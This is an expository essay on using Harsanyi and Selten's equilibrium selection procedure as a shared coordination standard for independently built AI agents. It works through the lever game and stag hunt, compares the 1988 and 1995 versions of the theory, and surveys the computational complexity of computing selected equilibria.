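# Shared equilibrium selection rules as coordination protocols for independently built AI agents

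## Why separately built agents miscoordinate, and what a selection rule would do

Equilibrium selection is the branch of game theory that studies situations with several stable outcomes, where the participants do well only if they all settle on the same one. The usual example is traffic, which works if everybody drives on the left or everybody drives on the right, but a mixture causes collisions. *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, published in 1988 by the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, gives a procedure for picking one stable outcome of any finite game. They meant it as a theory of what rational players do. Such a procedure could also serve as an engineering standard for AI agents, programs that choose actions on behalf of a person or a company. If every developer builds in the same public procedure, agents that have never interacted can each compute the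 same answer.

Miscoordination matters in practice because different companies build agents that have to work around each other. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) mentions road vehicles from Waymo, Tesla and Wayve, and coding software in which agents running on different providers' language models write code together.

### Games and equilibria

A game, in the technical sense, consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player, which assigns a number to every combination of actions. In the standard setting that van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, describes, the players choose at the same time and independently. A strategy can be a single action (a pure strategy) or a probability for each action (a mixed strategy). A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected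 payoff against what the others are doing. An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one per player, each of which is a best response to the rest. If s is the whole set of strategies, uᵢ is the payoff of player i, and (tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) is the same set with player i alone switching to tᵢ, the condition is

uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative tᵢ.

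In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize, but the theorem does not guarantee that there is only one.

Van Damme also explains why equilibria matter. Suppose a public theory advises each player what to do. If the advice is not an equilibrium, some player who knows the theory does better by ignoring it, so the theory is self-defeating. This argument works only if the theory gives one recommendation per game, but many games have several equilibria that pass the test.

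Two-player games of pure conflict, such as chess, go or two-handed poker, are an exception. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that optimal strategies are interchangeable in these games, so neither player does worse when their strategies come from different equilibria. This no longer holds when the players need to cooperate.

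### The lever game and the stag hunt

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduces the lever game, in which two agents each pull one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. If they pull the same lever, each receives 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, both receive 0.

Both agents pulling lever 4 is an equilibrium, since either would drop from 1 to 0 by switching alone. The same reasoning applies to every other lever, including the tenth. Counting mixed strategies, there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 equilibria, exactly one for each non-empty set of levers that both agents randomize over.

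If one agent pulls lever 4 and the other pulls lever 7, both get 0, even though each has played its part of an equilibrium with a payoff of 1 and made the best choice against the partner it expected. Two agents that pulled any of the ten levers at random would average 0.099. Two agents that know all the payoffs, discard the tenth lever as inferior and choose at random among the other nine average 1/9, or about 0.11, which is only slightly better.

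The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but can each catch a hare alone. Each cell below gives the first agent's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second agent plays Stag | Second agent plays Hare |
|---|---|---|
| First agent plays Stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| First agent plays Hare | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both agents playing Stag is an equilibrium, because an agent that switches alone drops from 9 to 8. Both playing Hare is also an equilibrium, because an agent that switches alone drops from 7 to 0. If one plays Stag and the other plays Hare, each has played its part of a different equilibrium. The Stag player gets 0 and the pair gets a total of 8, compared with 18 if both had played Stag or 14 if both had played Hare.

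Let p be the probability that the other agent plays Stag. The expected payoff is 9p for Stag and 8p + 7(1 − p) for Hare, so Stag is better only when p is above 7/8. An agent that is 80 per cent confident that its partner will play Stag should therefore play Hare, which has an expected payoff of 7.8, compared with 7.2 for Stag.

People find this game hard too. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) had volunteers at the University of Manchester play a stag hunt with payoffs of 1,000, 900, 700 and 0, which has the same threshold of 7/8. Each volunteer played ten rounds, each against a different opponent. When players couldn't exchange messages, 27 per cent of pairings ended in a mismatch and only 5.5 per cent reached the best outcome for both. In the rest, about two thirds, both players chose the safe action.

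### Why better reasoning is not enough

However intelligent an agent is, it cannot work out the right choice in the lever game, because the nine good levers have identical payoffs. Even an agent that knows everything about the game, including all 1,023 equilibria, has no idea which lever its partner will pull.

The stag hunt looks more promising because one equilibrium is better for both agents, but the reasoning for choosing it is circular. Stag is the better choice only for an agent that expects its partner to choose Stag with a probability above 7/8, and the partner's choice depends on the same expectation about the first agent. Two agents that both expect Hare are as consistent as two that both expect Stag. In a passage that Clark and colleagues quote, Harsanyi and Selten concede that players will not reliably choose the equilibrium that is better for everyone (payoff dominance) unless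 this preference is part of their concept of rationality from the start. Somebody has to add the preference as an assumption, because even a cleverer player cannot derive it from the payoffs.

More computing does not obviously help either. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) analyses a learning process that itself determines which equilibrium training reaches, so more samples, a larger network or longer training do not change the result. Planning software has a related difficulty. In a simulated chase in *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025), the pursuer and evader each compute a joint plan separately. The pursuer finds an equilibrium in which the evader turns right at the boundary, while the evader finds one in which it turns left, so each has a wrong model of its opponent.

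The most recent evidence comes from Hayler and colleagues, who had language models play a small signalling game. One agent sees a cat or a dog, and the other has to guess which. The first agent can switch a light on or leave it off for free, or take the safe option and pay to let its partner see the animal, which secures a payoff of 5 for both. A correct guess from the light alone would bring 10, but nothing settles whether "on" means cat or dog. In one failed episode, Gemini 3 Pro used the light for "cat" after noting that there was no inherent reason for either reading, while GPT-5.2 took "light on means dog" to be the natural convention. Stronger models did not reliably do better. Qwen3-14B, a small model, found the safe option, but the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. More reasoning effort made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the safe option more often, yet the newer GPT-5.6 Sol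 chose it far less often than GPT-5.2. Because this is a toy game with mixed results, the safest reading is that capability and coordination are separate, at least for now.

### Conventions, focal points and first meetings

People instead rely largely on convention, a regular way of solving a coordination problem that works because others follow it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of driving on the right in the United States, and cites David Hume's two men in a rowing boat, who fall into the same stroke without any agreement. It adds that most theories of convention share the thesis that there are equally good alternatives and that general rational considerations do not decide between them. The nine levers are alternatives of this kind.

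Where no convention exists, players may still coordinate on a focal point, an option that stands out to all of them for reasons outside the payoffs, such as its name or position. The economist Thomas Schelling's example is two friends who have lost each other in New York and must guess where to meet. Language models also look for focal points. In a reasoning trace that *GT-HarmBench* (2026) reproduces, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises a game with two equally good matches, Alpha and Beta, notes that the parties cannot communicate, and chooses Alpha as the focal option. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a salience function to score how much each equilibrium stands out to a player, and the focal equilibrium is the one with the highest score. Players can coordinate this way if their scores agree. Hu and colleagues note that focal points usually depend on labels whose meaning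 the players already share, and two agents from different developers may have no such labels.

Self-play, the usual way of training agents, hides the problem. An agent trains with partners from its own training run, often copies of itself, and they all learn to choose the same arbitrary lever. Cross-play tests the agent with partners that were trained or built separately. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, self-play agents earned 1.0 on the lever game in training but failed entirely with agents from other runs. Treutlein and colleagues give the example of robots that learn by self-play to avoid collisions. Robots from each run will settle at random on swerving left or right, so they will crash half the time when they meet robots from a separate run.

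Zero-shot coordination is the harder task of coordinating with a separately built partner at the first meeting, without having trained together. The designers cannot agree in advance on what to do in a particular game, because they do not know which games will come up, but they can agree on a general method. Hu and colleagues ask which learning rule independent designers should adopt, and Treutlein and colleagues identify the task as a problem of selecting an equilibrium from the optimal strategies of a fully cooperative game.

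### What a selection rule must satisfy

Such designers could use a universal selection rule, a function f that takes any game G in some class and returns one equilibrium f(G). Each agent then plays the strategy that f(G) assigns to its position. The rule is deterministic even when the strategies it returns are randomized. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) distinguishes choosing an equilibrium before play from choosing actions during play, and notes that a Nash equilibrium needs coordination only before play, because each player can randomize independently. So if all agents apply the same f to the same game, they are in equilibrium, and none gains by departing from the rule.

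To work as a protocol between separately built agents, the rule has to meet five requirements. The first is that it must cover every game the agents meet. A rule for two players doesn't help at a junction when a third car arrives. Harsanyi and Selten made this a postulate. In van Damme's summary, a theory of rationality should be universally applicable, and its recommendation should be self-enforcing and unique.

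The protocol must also select a single equilibrium. "Play the equilibrium with the highest payoff" fails to do this in the lever game, because nine equilibria tie for the highest payoff.

The rule must also give the same answer to agents that label the game differently. Two games are isomorphic if they differ only in the names of players and actions, as when one developer numbers the levers from the left and another from the right. If φ translates one version into the other, the rule must satisfy f(φ(G)) = φ(f(G)), so that both agents choose the same physical lever. Alphabetical order fails this condition because, as Hayler and colleagues point out, "cat" comes before "dog" in English, while *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

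Symmetries make this requirement demanding. A symmetry of a game is a relabelling of players or actions that leaves all payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, any reordering of the nine good levers is a symmetry if it is the same for both agents. A rule that ignores labels cannot pick out lever 4, because only its label distinguishes it from lever 7. This leaves three of the 1,023 equilibria: both agents pull the tenth lever, for an expected payoff of 0.9; both randomize over the nine good levers, for 0.11; or both randomize over all ten, for 0.099. If all ten levers pay 1, so that none stands out, Hu and colleagues calculate that agents using such a rule can expect no more than 0.1. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* that players may strongly prefer equilibria that do not respect a game's symmetries, if they can coordinate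 on them.

Each agent must be able to compute the rule's answer before it has to act. This is a serious obstacle in large games, where Treutlein and colleagues consider Harsanyi and Selten's solution infeasible.

Finally, each agent must know that the others use the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* explains that every member of a group can know a fact without knowing whether the others know it. Suppose that two agents both contain a rule that selects Stag, but each assigns only an 80 per cent probability to the other having it and expects the other to play Hare otherwise. This is below the 7/8 threshold for playing Stag, so both play Hare even though both have the rule. Publishing a rule does not create the necessary confidence. *General Social Agents* (2025) used a slightly modified version of Harsanyi and Selten's procedure to obtain one equilibrium for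 every game in its dataset, but only as a benchmark for predicting behaviour, and it notes that there is no universally agreed criterion for choosing among equilibria.

### Shared and conflicting interests

How much a rule can achieve depends on what the agents want. In the lever game, the agents share all interests. Neither cares which of the nine good levers they pull as long as they match, so any rule that makes them match on one of those levers is as good as any other.

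In the stag hunt, the agents agree that both playing Stag is better than both playing Hare, but playing Stag is risky. A selection rule has to prioritize either the higher payoff or the safer action (roughly, risk dominance). An agent that follows a rule selecting Stag would lose 7 if its partner played Hare.

Agents may also want different equilibria. Tewolde and colleagues use the game of chicken, in which both agents get 0 if both give way and −10 if neither does; if only one gives way, it gets −1 and the other gets 1. The two pure equilibria have different winners. If each agent plays its part in the equilibrium that is best for itself, neither gives way, which is the worst outcome in the game. In simulations in *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), two agents of the same type failed in a similar way at "battle of the sexes", a game where the players want to go out together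 but prefer different events. Each agent held to its own favourite, and both received nothing. In games like these, a selection rule also decides who wins, which gives developers a reason to argue about the rule. The background paper to the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics credits Schelling with the point that almost all decisions involving several people mix common and conflicting interests, as these games do.

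All of these games allow alternatives to a selection rule. Agents can learn conventions by inferring from data or repeated play how their partners behave, and adapting. Developers can train their agents with other-play, a method from Hu and colleagues, which rewards strategies that still work when each agent's labels are shuffled according to the game's symmetries. Agents can also exchange messages before they act and try to agree on an equilibrium case by case.

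## The Harsanyi–Selten rule used as a protocol

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, Harsanyi and Selten design their procedure for noncooperative games, in which players cannot make binding agreements. They extend it to cooperative games, which allow such agreements, by rewriting them as noncooperative bargaining games.

The wish for a single solution goes back to Nash, who, as van Damme recounts, held that a rational prediction should be unique and that the players should be able to use it. His bargaining game shows why uniqueness is hard to achieve. Two players each demand a share of a sum and receive it only if the demands together don't exceed the sum. Every pair of demands that exactly uses up the sum is an equilibrium, so equilibrium alone doesn't determine who gets what. Nash proposed the division with the largest product of gains, and Harsanyi and Selten used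 this property as a guide in developing their theory.

Harsanyi and Selten's main assumption, which they call endogenous expectations, is that the solution depends only on the mathematical structure of the game and not on its context. This suits a protocol, since two developers who share only the rule and a description of the game can compute the same answer. But it excludes the conventions and focal points that people rely on.

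### From the game to a list of candidates

A developer who implements the rule starts by putting the game in standard form. For a game with one simultaneous move, this is the payoff table. If a player may have to move several times, the standard form splits that player into separate decision-makers, one for each situation in which the player might have to move, and records which of them belong to the same player. The rule then assumes that every decision-maker picks each action by mistake with a small probability ε. The developer solves the game with these mistakes and takes the limit of the solutions as ε goes to zero. The mistakes eliminate equilibria that depend on threats nobody would carry out. According to van Damme, Harsanyi and Selten's book does not address whether the limit exists and refers to an unpublished working paper instead.

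The next step is to look for cells, which are groups of decision-makers whose incentives do not depend on what anybody outside the group does. Outsiders may multiply the group's payoffs by a positive number or add a constant, but neither changes which action is best. The rule solves the smallest cells first, inserts their solutions and then solves the rest of the game.

This order can change the result, as a three-player game in van Damme's survey shows. The third player can stop the game, in which case everybody gets 1, or let the other two choose between A and B. If both choose A, all three players get 2. If both choose B, those two get 3 each and the third player gets 0. If their choices differ, everybody gets 0. Continuing and matching on A is an equilibrium that is better for all three than stopping. But the rule doesn't select it, because the choice between A and B is a cell and has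 to be solved first. B is better for both players in that cell, so the third player expects 0 from continuing and stops the game, which leaves everybody with 1. A developer who programmed "choose the equilibrium that is best for everybody" would have implemented a different rule.

The rule then reduces the game by removing inferior actions and replacing each set of equivalent actions with an even mixture of them. An action is inferior if some other action is a best response to all the same beliefs and to additional ones. If a removal creates a new cell, the procedure returns to the previous step.

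The rule draws its candidate equilibria from formations. A formation is a set of actions for each decision-maker that contains every best response to any belief that the others will act within their sets. A primitive formation has no smaller formation inside it. If two actions are each the only best response to the other, the pair is a primitive formation. Larger primitive formations can contain several equilibria, and the rule picks one by tracing from the even mixture over the formation's actions. The result is one candidate per primitive formation, usually far fewer candidates than equilibria.

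### Payoff dominance, risk dominance and tracing

The rule compares the candidates in pairs. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player a higher payoff. If neither payoff-dominates the other, the rule uses risk dominance, which favors the less risky one. The rule keeps the least dominated candidates and repeats the comparison until the list stops shrinking. If one candidate is left, it is the solution.

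If several candidates are left, they are tied. The rule averages them, traces from this average to an equilibrium, and replaces the tied candidates on the list with that equilibrium. It then compares the new equilibrium with the candidates eliminated in the last round.

For two players with two actions each, risk dominance has a simple formula. Let dᵢ(s) be the amount that player i loses by abandoning equilibrium s alone. Then s risk-dominates s′ if

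d₁(s) × d₂(s) > d₁(s′) × d₂(s′).

Harsanyi and Selten derive this comparison from four axioms. One requires that the comparison depend only on the players' best responses, and another that raising a player's payoff from an equilibrium never make the comparison less favorable to that equilibrium. *Playing it Safe* (2023) states a shorter test for games that are also symmetric. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is best against a partner who plays each action with probability 1/2.

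Larger games need the tracing procedure, which has two parts. The first part constructs a shared initial belief about what everybody will do. Suppose the candidates are s and s′. Each player thinks the others already know which of the two is the solution, assigns probability z to s and 1 − z to s′, and chooses a best response. The others don't know this player's z, so they treat all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The initial probability of an action is therefore the share of z values for which that action is best.

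The second part adjusts these beliefs until they are consistent. Call the initial belief p. For each number t between 0 and 1, the procedure constructs a game in which player i's payoff is

t × uᵢ(s) + (1 − t) × uᵢ(sᵢ, p₋ᵢ).

At t = 0 each player responds to the initial belief, whatever the others do. At t = 1 the players play the original game. The procedure starts from the equilibrium at t = 0 and follows it as t rises to 1, where it reaches an equilibrium of the original game.

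Suppose two agents play the stag hunt with payoffs of 9, 8, 7 and 0. The first initially expects its partner to play Stag with a probability of 95 per cent, and the second with a probability of 50 per cent. At t = 0 the first agent plays Stag and the second plays Hare. As t rises, the first agent gives more weight to its partner's actual play, and at t ≈ 0.08 it switches to Hare. The second agent would have switched to Stag only at t = 0.75. Both now play Hare and have no reason to switch again, so the trace ends with both playing Hare.

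Sometimes both players want to switch at the same t, and the path forks. For these cases Harsanyi and Selten have a logarithmic version of tracing, which adds a small penalty for giving any action a probability close to zero. The penalty keeps the path from forking, and the procedure then shrinks the penalty to zero. Schanuel and colleagues found gaps in the original argument in 1991, but van Damme reports that they also repaired it, and that the two versions agree whenever the linear one gives an answer. Following the path can take a lot of computation in large games.

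### The stag hunt under the 1988 rule

The early steps leave the stag hunt unchanged. Each agent moves once, so the standard form is the payoff table. Each agent's best action depends on the other's, so there is no smaller cell to solve first. Neither action is inferior, because each is the only best response to a partner who is sure to play the same action. This gives two candidate equilibria, one in which both agents play Stag and one in which both play Hare. The game's third equilibrium, in which each agent plays Stag with probability 7/8, is not a candidate.

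Each agent gets 9 if both play Stag and 7 if both play Hare, so the 1988 rule selects Stag by payoff dominance alone.

Risk dominance would have given the opposite answer. Stag is the better choice only if z, the probability that the partner plays Stag, is at least 7/8. The values from 7/8 to 1 make up one eighth of the range, so the initial belief puts a probability of 1/8 on Stag. Under this belief, the expected payoff is 9/8 = 1.125 for Stag and 8/8 + 49/8 = 7.125 for Hare, so both agents start at Hare. The payoffs during tracing are then 1.125(1 − t) for Stag and 7t + 7.125(1 − t) for Hare. Hare is better for every t, so the trace ends at Hare.

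The formula also selects Hare, which has the larger product of the two agents' losses from deviating alone. An agent that deviates alone from the Stag equilibrium loses 9 − 8 = 1, and one that deviates alone from the Hare equilibrium loses 7 − 0 = 7, so the products are 1 for Stag and 49 for Hare. Hare also has the higher expected payoff against a partner who plays each action with probability 1/2, at 7.5 compared with 4.5 for Stag.

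The rule therefore selects Stag only because Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance. Van Damme finds their arguments for this ranking "not fully convincing".

### Whether rational players need the principle

One objection is that the principle is superfluous because rational players would choose the better equilibrium anyway. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) discusses this using the Hi-Lo game, in which both players get 2 if they both choose High, 1 if they both choose Low, and nothing if they differ. In experiments, almost everyone chooses High. An appealing but questionable explanation is that a player with no information about the partner should assign each action a probability of 1/2, which makes High worth 1 and Low worth 1/2.

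Gold and Colman reject the argument because it contradicts its own assumption. If it were valid, the partner would reason the same way and choose High with certainty, rather than with the assumed probability of 1/2. The argument also doesn't help in the stag hunt, where the same assumption leads to Hare.

They offer team reasoning instead. A team reasoner works out what would be best for the pair and plays their part in it, whereas an ordinary player decides what to do based on what the partner will probably do. In the stag hunt, the pair does best when both play Stag, so two team reasoners play Stag. This account needs no separate payoff-dominance principle, because the choice follows from treating the pair as a single agent with its own goal.

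Making agents altruistic, even thoroughly so, is not enough to get this result. Suppose each player maximises a weighted average of both players' payoffs. In Hi-Lo both players always receive the same payoff, so the average equals the original payoff and the game is unchanged. The stag hunt becomes at best a kind of Hi-Lo. In both games the agents still have to select between two equilibria.

The objection to team reasoning is that it still needs an extra assumption. Two players reach Stag this way only if it is common knowledge between them that both reason as a team. Gold and Colman also see large and probably insuperable problems in showing that rationality requires people to identify with a group. This matters a great deal for a theory of rational behaviour but less for a protocol, because developers do not have to derive payoff dominance from anything. They can write it into the standard,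 as they would a voltage or a file format, and then they need good evidence that the other agents follow the same standard.

### The 1995 revision

Harsanyi changed his mind about payoff dominance because of an argument by the economist Robert Aumann, according to Gold and Colman. Harsanyi and Selten had held that risk matters only when players are unsure what the others will do, which suggests that an agreement to play Stag would hold without enforcement. Aumann pointed out that each player wants the other to play Stag regardless of what they intend to do themselves, so a promise to play Stag is no evidence that a player intends to keep it. A hare hunter, for example, gets 8 instead of 7 if the partner goes for the stag.

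Harsanyi (1995), in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy. He uses these measures to estimate a "theoretical probability" that each equilibrium will emerge, and selects the equilibrium with the highest probability. Van Damme confirms that this theory doesn't use payoff comparisons and selects the least risky of all the equilibria directly, instead of comparing them in pairs. In the stag hunt, the theory should select Hare, since an agent loses 7 by leaving the Hare equilibrium and only 1 by leaving the Stag equilibrium.

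Suppose one developer implements the 1988 theory and another the 1995 theory. Both can truthfully claim to use Harsanyi's theory of equilibrium selection. When their agents meet in the stag hunt, the 1988 agent plays Stag and gets 0, and the 1995 agent plays Hare and gets 8. Two 1988 agents would each get 9, and two 1995 agents would each get 7.

The mismatch hurts only the 1988 agent. The 1995 agent does slightly better against the wrong version than against its own, so its developer might not notice that anything is wrong. A developer who has to choose a version without knowing what others have chosen faces the stag hunt's payoffs again. The 1988 version gets 9 if the other agent also uses it and 0 if not, while the 1995 version gets 8 against the 1988 version and 7 against itself. The 1988 version is the better choice only if at least seven eighths of the agents it will meet in such games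 also use it. The rule cannot settle the choice, because its answer depends on which version is applied, so the developers have to name the version in the standard.

### Other places where versions can differ

Naming the year is not enough, because later authors have altered other parts of the procedure. Dong and Zhang (2026), in *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games*, study games in which players get something only if they all choose the same action. Their procedure starts with every player choosing at random and gradually gives more weight to the payoffs and less to a logarithmic penalty. For two players, they prove that it ends at the action with the largest sum of the square roots of the payoffs, if that action is unique. In these games the Harsanyi–Selten rule instead selects the action with the largest product of payoffs, again if it is unique.

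The difference is easy to miss because both procedures involve tracing and a logarithmic penalty. Suppose that matching on A gives the first agent 16 and the second 1, matching on B gives each agent 5, and failing to match gives both nothing. The square roots of the payoffs add up to 5 for A and about 4.5 for B, so Dong and Zhang's procedure ends at A. The products of the payoffs are 16 for A and 25 for B, so the Harsanyi–Selten rule selects B. Two agents that used different procedures would therefore fail to match.

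Risk dominance also has several definitions for games with more than two players. Van Damme considers a stag hunt with n players, in which Stag pays 1 if everybody chooses it and 0 otherwise, and Hare always pays x. Pairwise risk dominance favours Stag if (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹ > x. Carlsson and van Damme's alternative assumes that players observe the payoffs with slight errors, and it favours Stag only if x < 1/n. For two players, both conditions reduce to x < 1/2. With three players and x = 0.35, the first favours Stag, since 0.65² is about 0.42, while the second favours Hare, since 0.35 is more than 1/3. The 1988 rule would select Stag here under either definition, because it applies payoff dominance first. A version without payoff dominance would have to specify which definition to use.

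Pairwise risk dominance can also be cyclic, with one equilibrium dominating a second, the second dominating a third, and the third dominating the first. Güth and Kalkofen proposed a replacement in 1989 that avoids such cycles, but van Damme describes their theory as incomplete because its result can depend on how one combines the individual players' risks.

Implementations of the rule can also differ. The benchmark selector in *General Social Agents* handles only symmetric two-player games. It sorts the equilibria into groups, discards any group without a symmetric equilibrium, and represents each remaining group by the first symmetric equilibrium it finds. This shortcut is reasonable for predicting behaviour, but it could cause failures in a protocol, because two solvers that list the equilibria in different orders might choose different representatives. Developers would probably need a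 shared reference implementation, or at least a shared set of test games with known answers.

### The lever game and the cost of symmetry

Harsanyi and Selten make it an axiom that isomorphic games have the same solution, apart from the names, so their rule cannot single out one of the nine levers that pay 1.

People coordinate using cues that a theory based only on payoffs leaves out. *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) cites extensive evidence that people coordinate very well on labels when all the equilibria have the same payoffs. In the paper's own experiments, two players claim discs on a table and can use the discs' positions to avoid claiming the same one, for example by each taking the nearer disc.

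The rule's selection in the lever game depends on how it treats ties. Each lever is the only best response to itself, so the candidates are the ten equilibria in which both agents pull the same lever, and the other 1,013 equilibria are excluded. The first round eliminates the tenth lever, because each of the other nine gives both agents a payoff of 1 instead of 0.9. Those nine are then tied, since favouring any one of them would violate the symmetry requirement.

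The rule therefore starts tracing from the average of the nine equilibria, in which each agent pulls each good lever with probability 1/9. This even mixture is already an equilibrium, and the logarithmic version of tracing, which treats the nine levers alike, stays there.

If the procedure ended here, the agents would get only 1/9, or about 0.11. But in van Damme's summary the rule now compares the mixture with the tenth lever, the candidate it eliminated in the previous round. The rule selects this lever, which gives both agents 0.9 and so payoff-dominates the mixture. The lever also risk-dominates the mixture, because it is the better choice for any agent that thinks its partner will pull it with a probability above about 11 per cent.

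This result comes from applying van Damme's summary to the lever game, which he does not analyze himself. It depends entirely on the clause that brings eliminated candidates back. Van Damme refers readers to a flow chart on page 127 of the book for the details, and the chapter on the solution concept is openly available as a working paper, *A general theory of equilibrium selection in games. Chapter 5* (Harsanyi and Selten, 1984). A developer should check the clause against the original text, because an agent that omits it will randomize over nine levers while its partner pulls the tenth, and both will get 0.

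The later theories also need a tie-breaking step. Dong and Zhang's theorem does not cover the lever game, because the nine good levers tie for the largest sum of square roots. Harsanyi's 1995 solution is the equilibrium with the highest theoretical probability, provided only one equilibrium has it. Any method that respects the lever game's symmetry gives all nine good levers the same probability, so this solution cannot select one of them.

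Even with the clause in place, raising a payoff can leave the agents worse off. If the tenth lever paid 1 instead of 0.9, all ten would be tied from the start, and there would be no eliminated candidate to bring back. The agents would randomize over the ten levers, and each agent's expected payoff would fall from 0.9 to 0.1. The symmetry requirement does similar harm in other games. In a two-round game with ten levers that Treutlein and colleagues describe, it prevents agents that have matched once from repeating the match. In games like battle of the sexes, it forces the agents to randomize between the two events.

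## What it costs to compute the selected equilibrium

Applying the Harsanyi–Selten rule to the stag hunt takes only a few lines of arithmetic. In larger games, the computation can grow so fast that no computer would finish before the agents have to act. The growth rate depends on both the selection rule and the game.

### Complexity classes

Computer scientists measure cost by how the number of steps grows with the length of the input. They treat a problem as easy if the steps grow no faster than a fixed power of the length, such as its square or cube (polynomial time). Several harder kinds of problem matter for equilibrium selection:

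- NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof of "yes", although finding the proof may take very long.
- PPAD contains search problems that always have a solution, because a path with a known start must also have an end.
- CLS contains search problems that a computer can solve by making small improvements until none is left, as in gradient descent.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
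- Graph isomorphism is the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their nodes.

A problem is hard for a class if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in the class. It is complete if it also belongs to the class. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for a complete problem of NP, PPAD, CLS or PSPACE, and most researchers doubt that one exists. PSPACE contains the other three classes, so its complete problems are at least as hard as theirs. Graph isomorphism is probably easier. Tewolde and colleagues note that no polynomial-time method for it is known, but that the best method, from 2016, comes fairly close.

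These results all concern the worst case. They imply that some games take a very large amount of computation to solve as they get larger, but an agent may never encounter such a game.

### One particular equilibrium or any equilibrium

Finding some equilibrium of a two-player game, no matter which, is PPAD-complete. The Harsanyi–Selten rule selects a particular equilibrium, often by following a tracing path to it. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2018) prove in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* that finding the equilibrium at the end of this path is PSPACE-complete, even with two players.

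Their proof starts from a puzzle about a huge network. Each node's name is a string of n binary digits, so with n = 100 there are more than 10³⁰ nodes. That is too many to write down, so two short programs compute the next node and the previous node from any node's name. Every node has at most one arrow leading in and one leading out, so the network consists of separate lines, loops and isolated nodes. The node whose name is all zeros starts a line.

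Suppose a tiny network has the lines 0 → 5 → 9 → 3 and 7 → 12 → 2. The task that defines PPAD is to find any end of a line other than 0. Here 3, 7 and 2 are all correct, and running the two programs on a node is enough to check it. Finding the other end of the line that starts at 0 is PSPACE-complete. Only 3 is correct for this task, and the two programs are no longer enough to check it, because running them shows that 3 is an end but not that it is on the same line as 0. The obvious way to find out is to follow the line from 0, which takes little memory but could take 10³⁰ steps in a large network.

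An agent can check a proposed equilibrium of a two-player game by comparing the payoffs of each player's actions. But to confirm that the tracing procedure leads to that equilibrium rather than another, the agent may have to follow the procedure's whole path.

To connect the puzzle to games, Goldberg and colleagues first draw the network inside a cube. They divide the cube into small cells and colour them so that a coloured thread represents each line. They then define a function that moves the points of the cube, leaving a point fixed only near the end of a thread. A much simpler function leaves only one point fixed, near the start of the thread for node 0. As they gradually turn the simple function into the complicated one, the fixed point must travel along this thread to its other end. It cannot cross to another thread because both functions push every point between threads in the same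 direction.

The last step rebuilds this as a game. Each player in a large game performs one arithmetic operation of the function, and an extra player switches between the simple and the complicated version. Goldberg and colleagues then convert this large game into a two-player game. As tracing raises its parameter t from 0 to 1, the switch moves from one version to the other. The equilibrium at the end of the path therefore reveals the end of the line, so a fast tracing method would solve the puzzle quickly.

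In the stag hunt, t only goes up, but in the hardest games the path has to turn back and lower t, and the number of reversals can grow exponentially with the size of the game. Accepting approximate answers does not obviously help. For three or more players, the theorem is already about approximate equilibria, although the permitted error is extremely small, and Goldberg and colleagues outline a version that permits a larger error.

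The theorem assumes a simple starting point, at which each player gets 1 for their first action and 0 for any other, whatever the opponent does. Goldberg and colleagues also sketch a proof for players who initially expect every action to be equally likely. The result covers only the tracing step, though they present it as one about the Harsanyi–Selten selection process. In the two-player game from the proof, the second player's starting action is worse than every alternative whatever the first player does, so the full 1988 rule would delete it before tracing. The theorem is therefore good evidence, though not quite a proof, that the full rule takes a lot of computation in the worst case.

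### Choosing the best equilibrium

A simpler rule than tracing, such as "play the equilibrium with the highest total payoff", can also be intractable. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) shows that it is NP-hard to determine whether a game has an equilibrium with a total payoff of at least a given amount. It is also NP-hard to determine whether any equilibrium is Pareto-optimal (no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another), whether there is more than one equilibrium, and whether a player ever uses a given action in equilibrium. Counting the equilibria is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem. These results hold even for two players with identical roles.

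Conitzer and Sandholm obtain these results by turning a logic puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to decide whether n yes-or-no variables can be assigned values that meet every condition on a list. In the game, each player can name a variable, a value for a variable, or a condition, or can play a fallback action f. Every assignment that meets all the conditions gives an equilibrium in which both players pick at random from its n values and get 1 each. The only other equilibrium is for both to play f, which gives them 0. A program that could determine whether the game has an equilibrium better than both playing f would therefore solve the puzzle, which is NP-complete.

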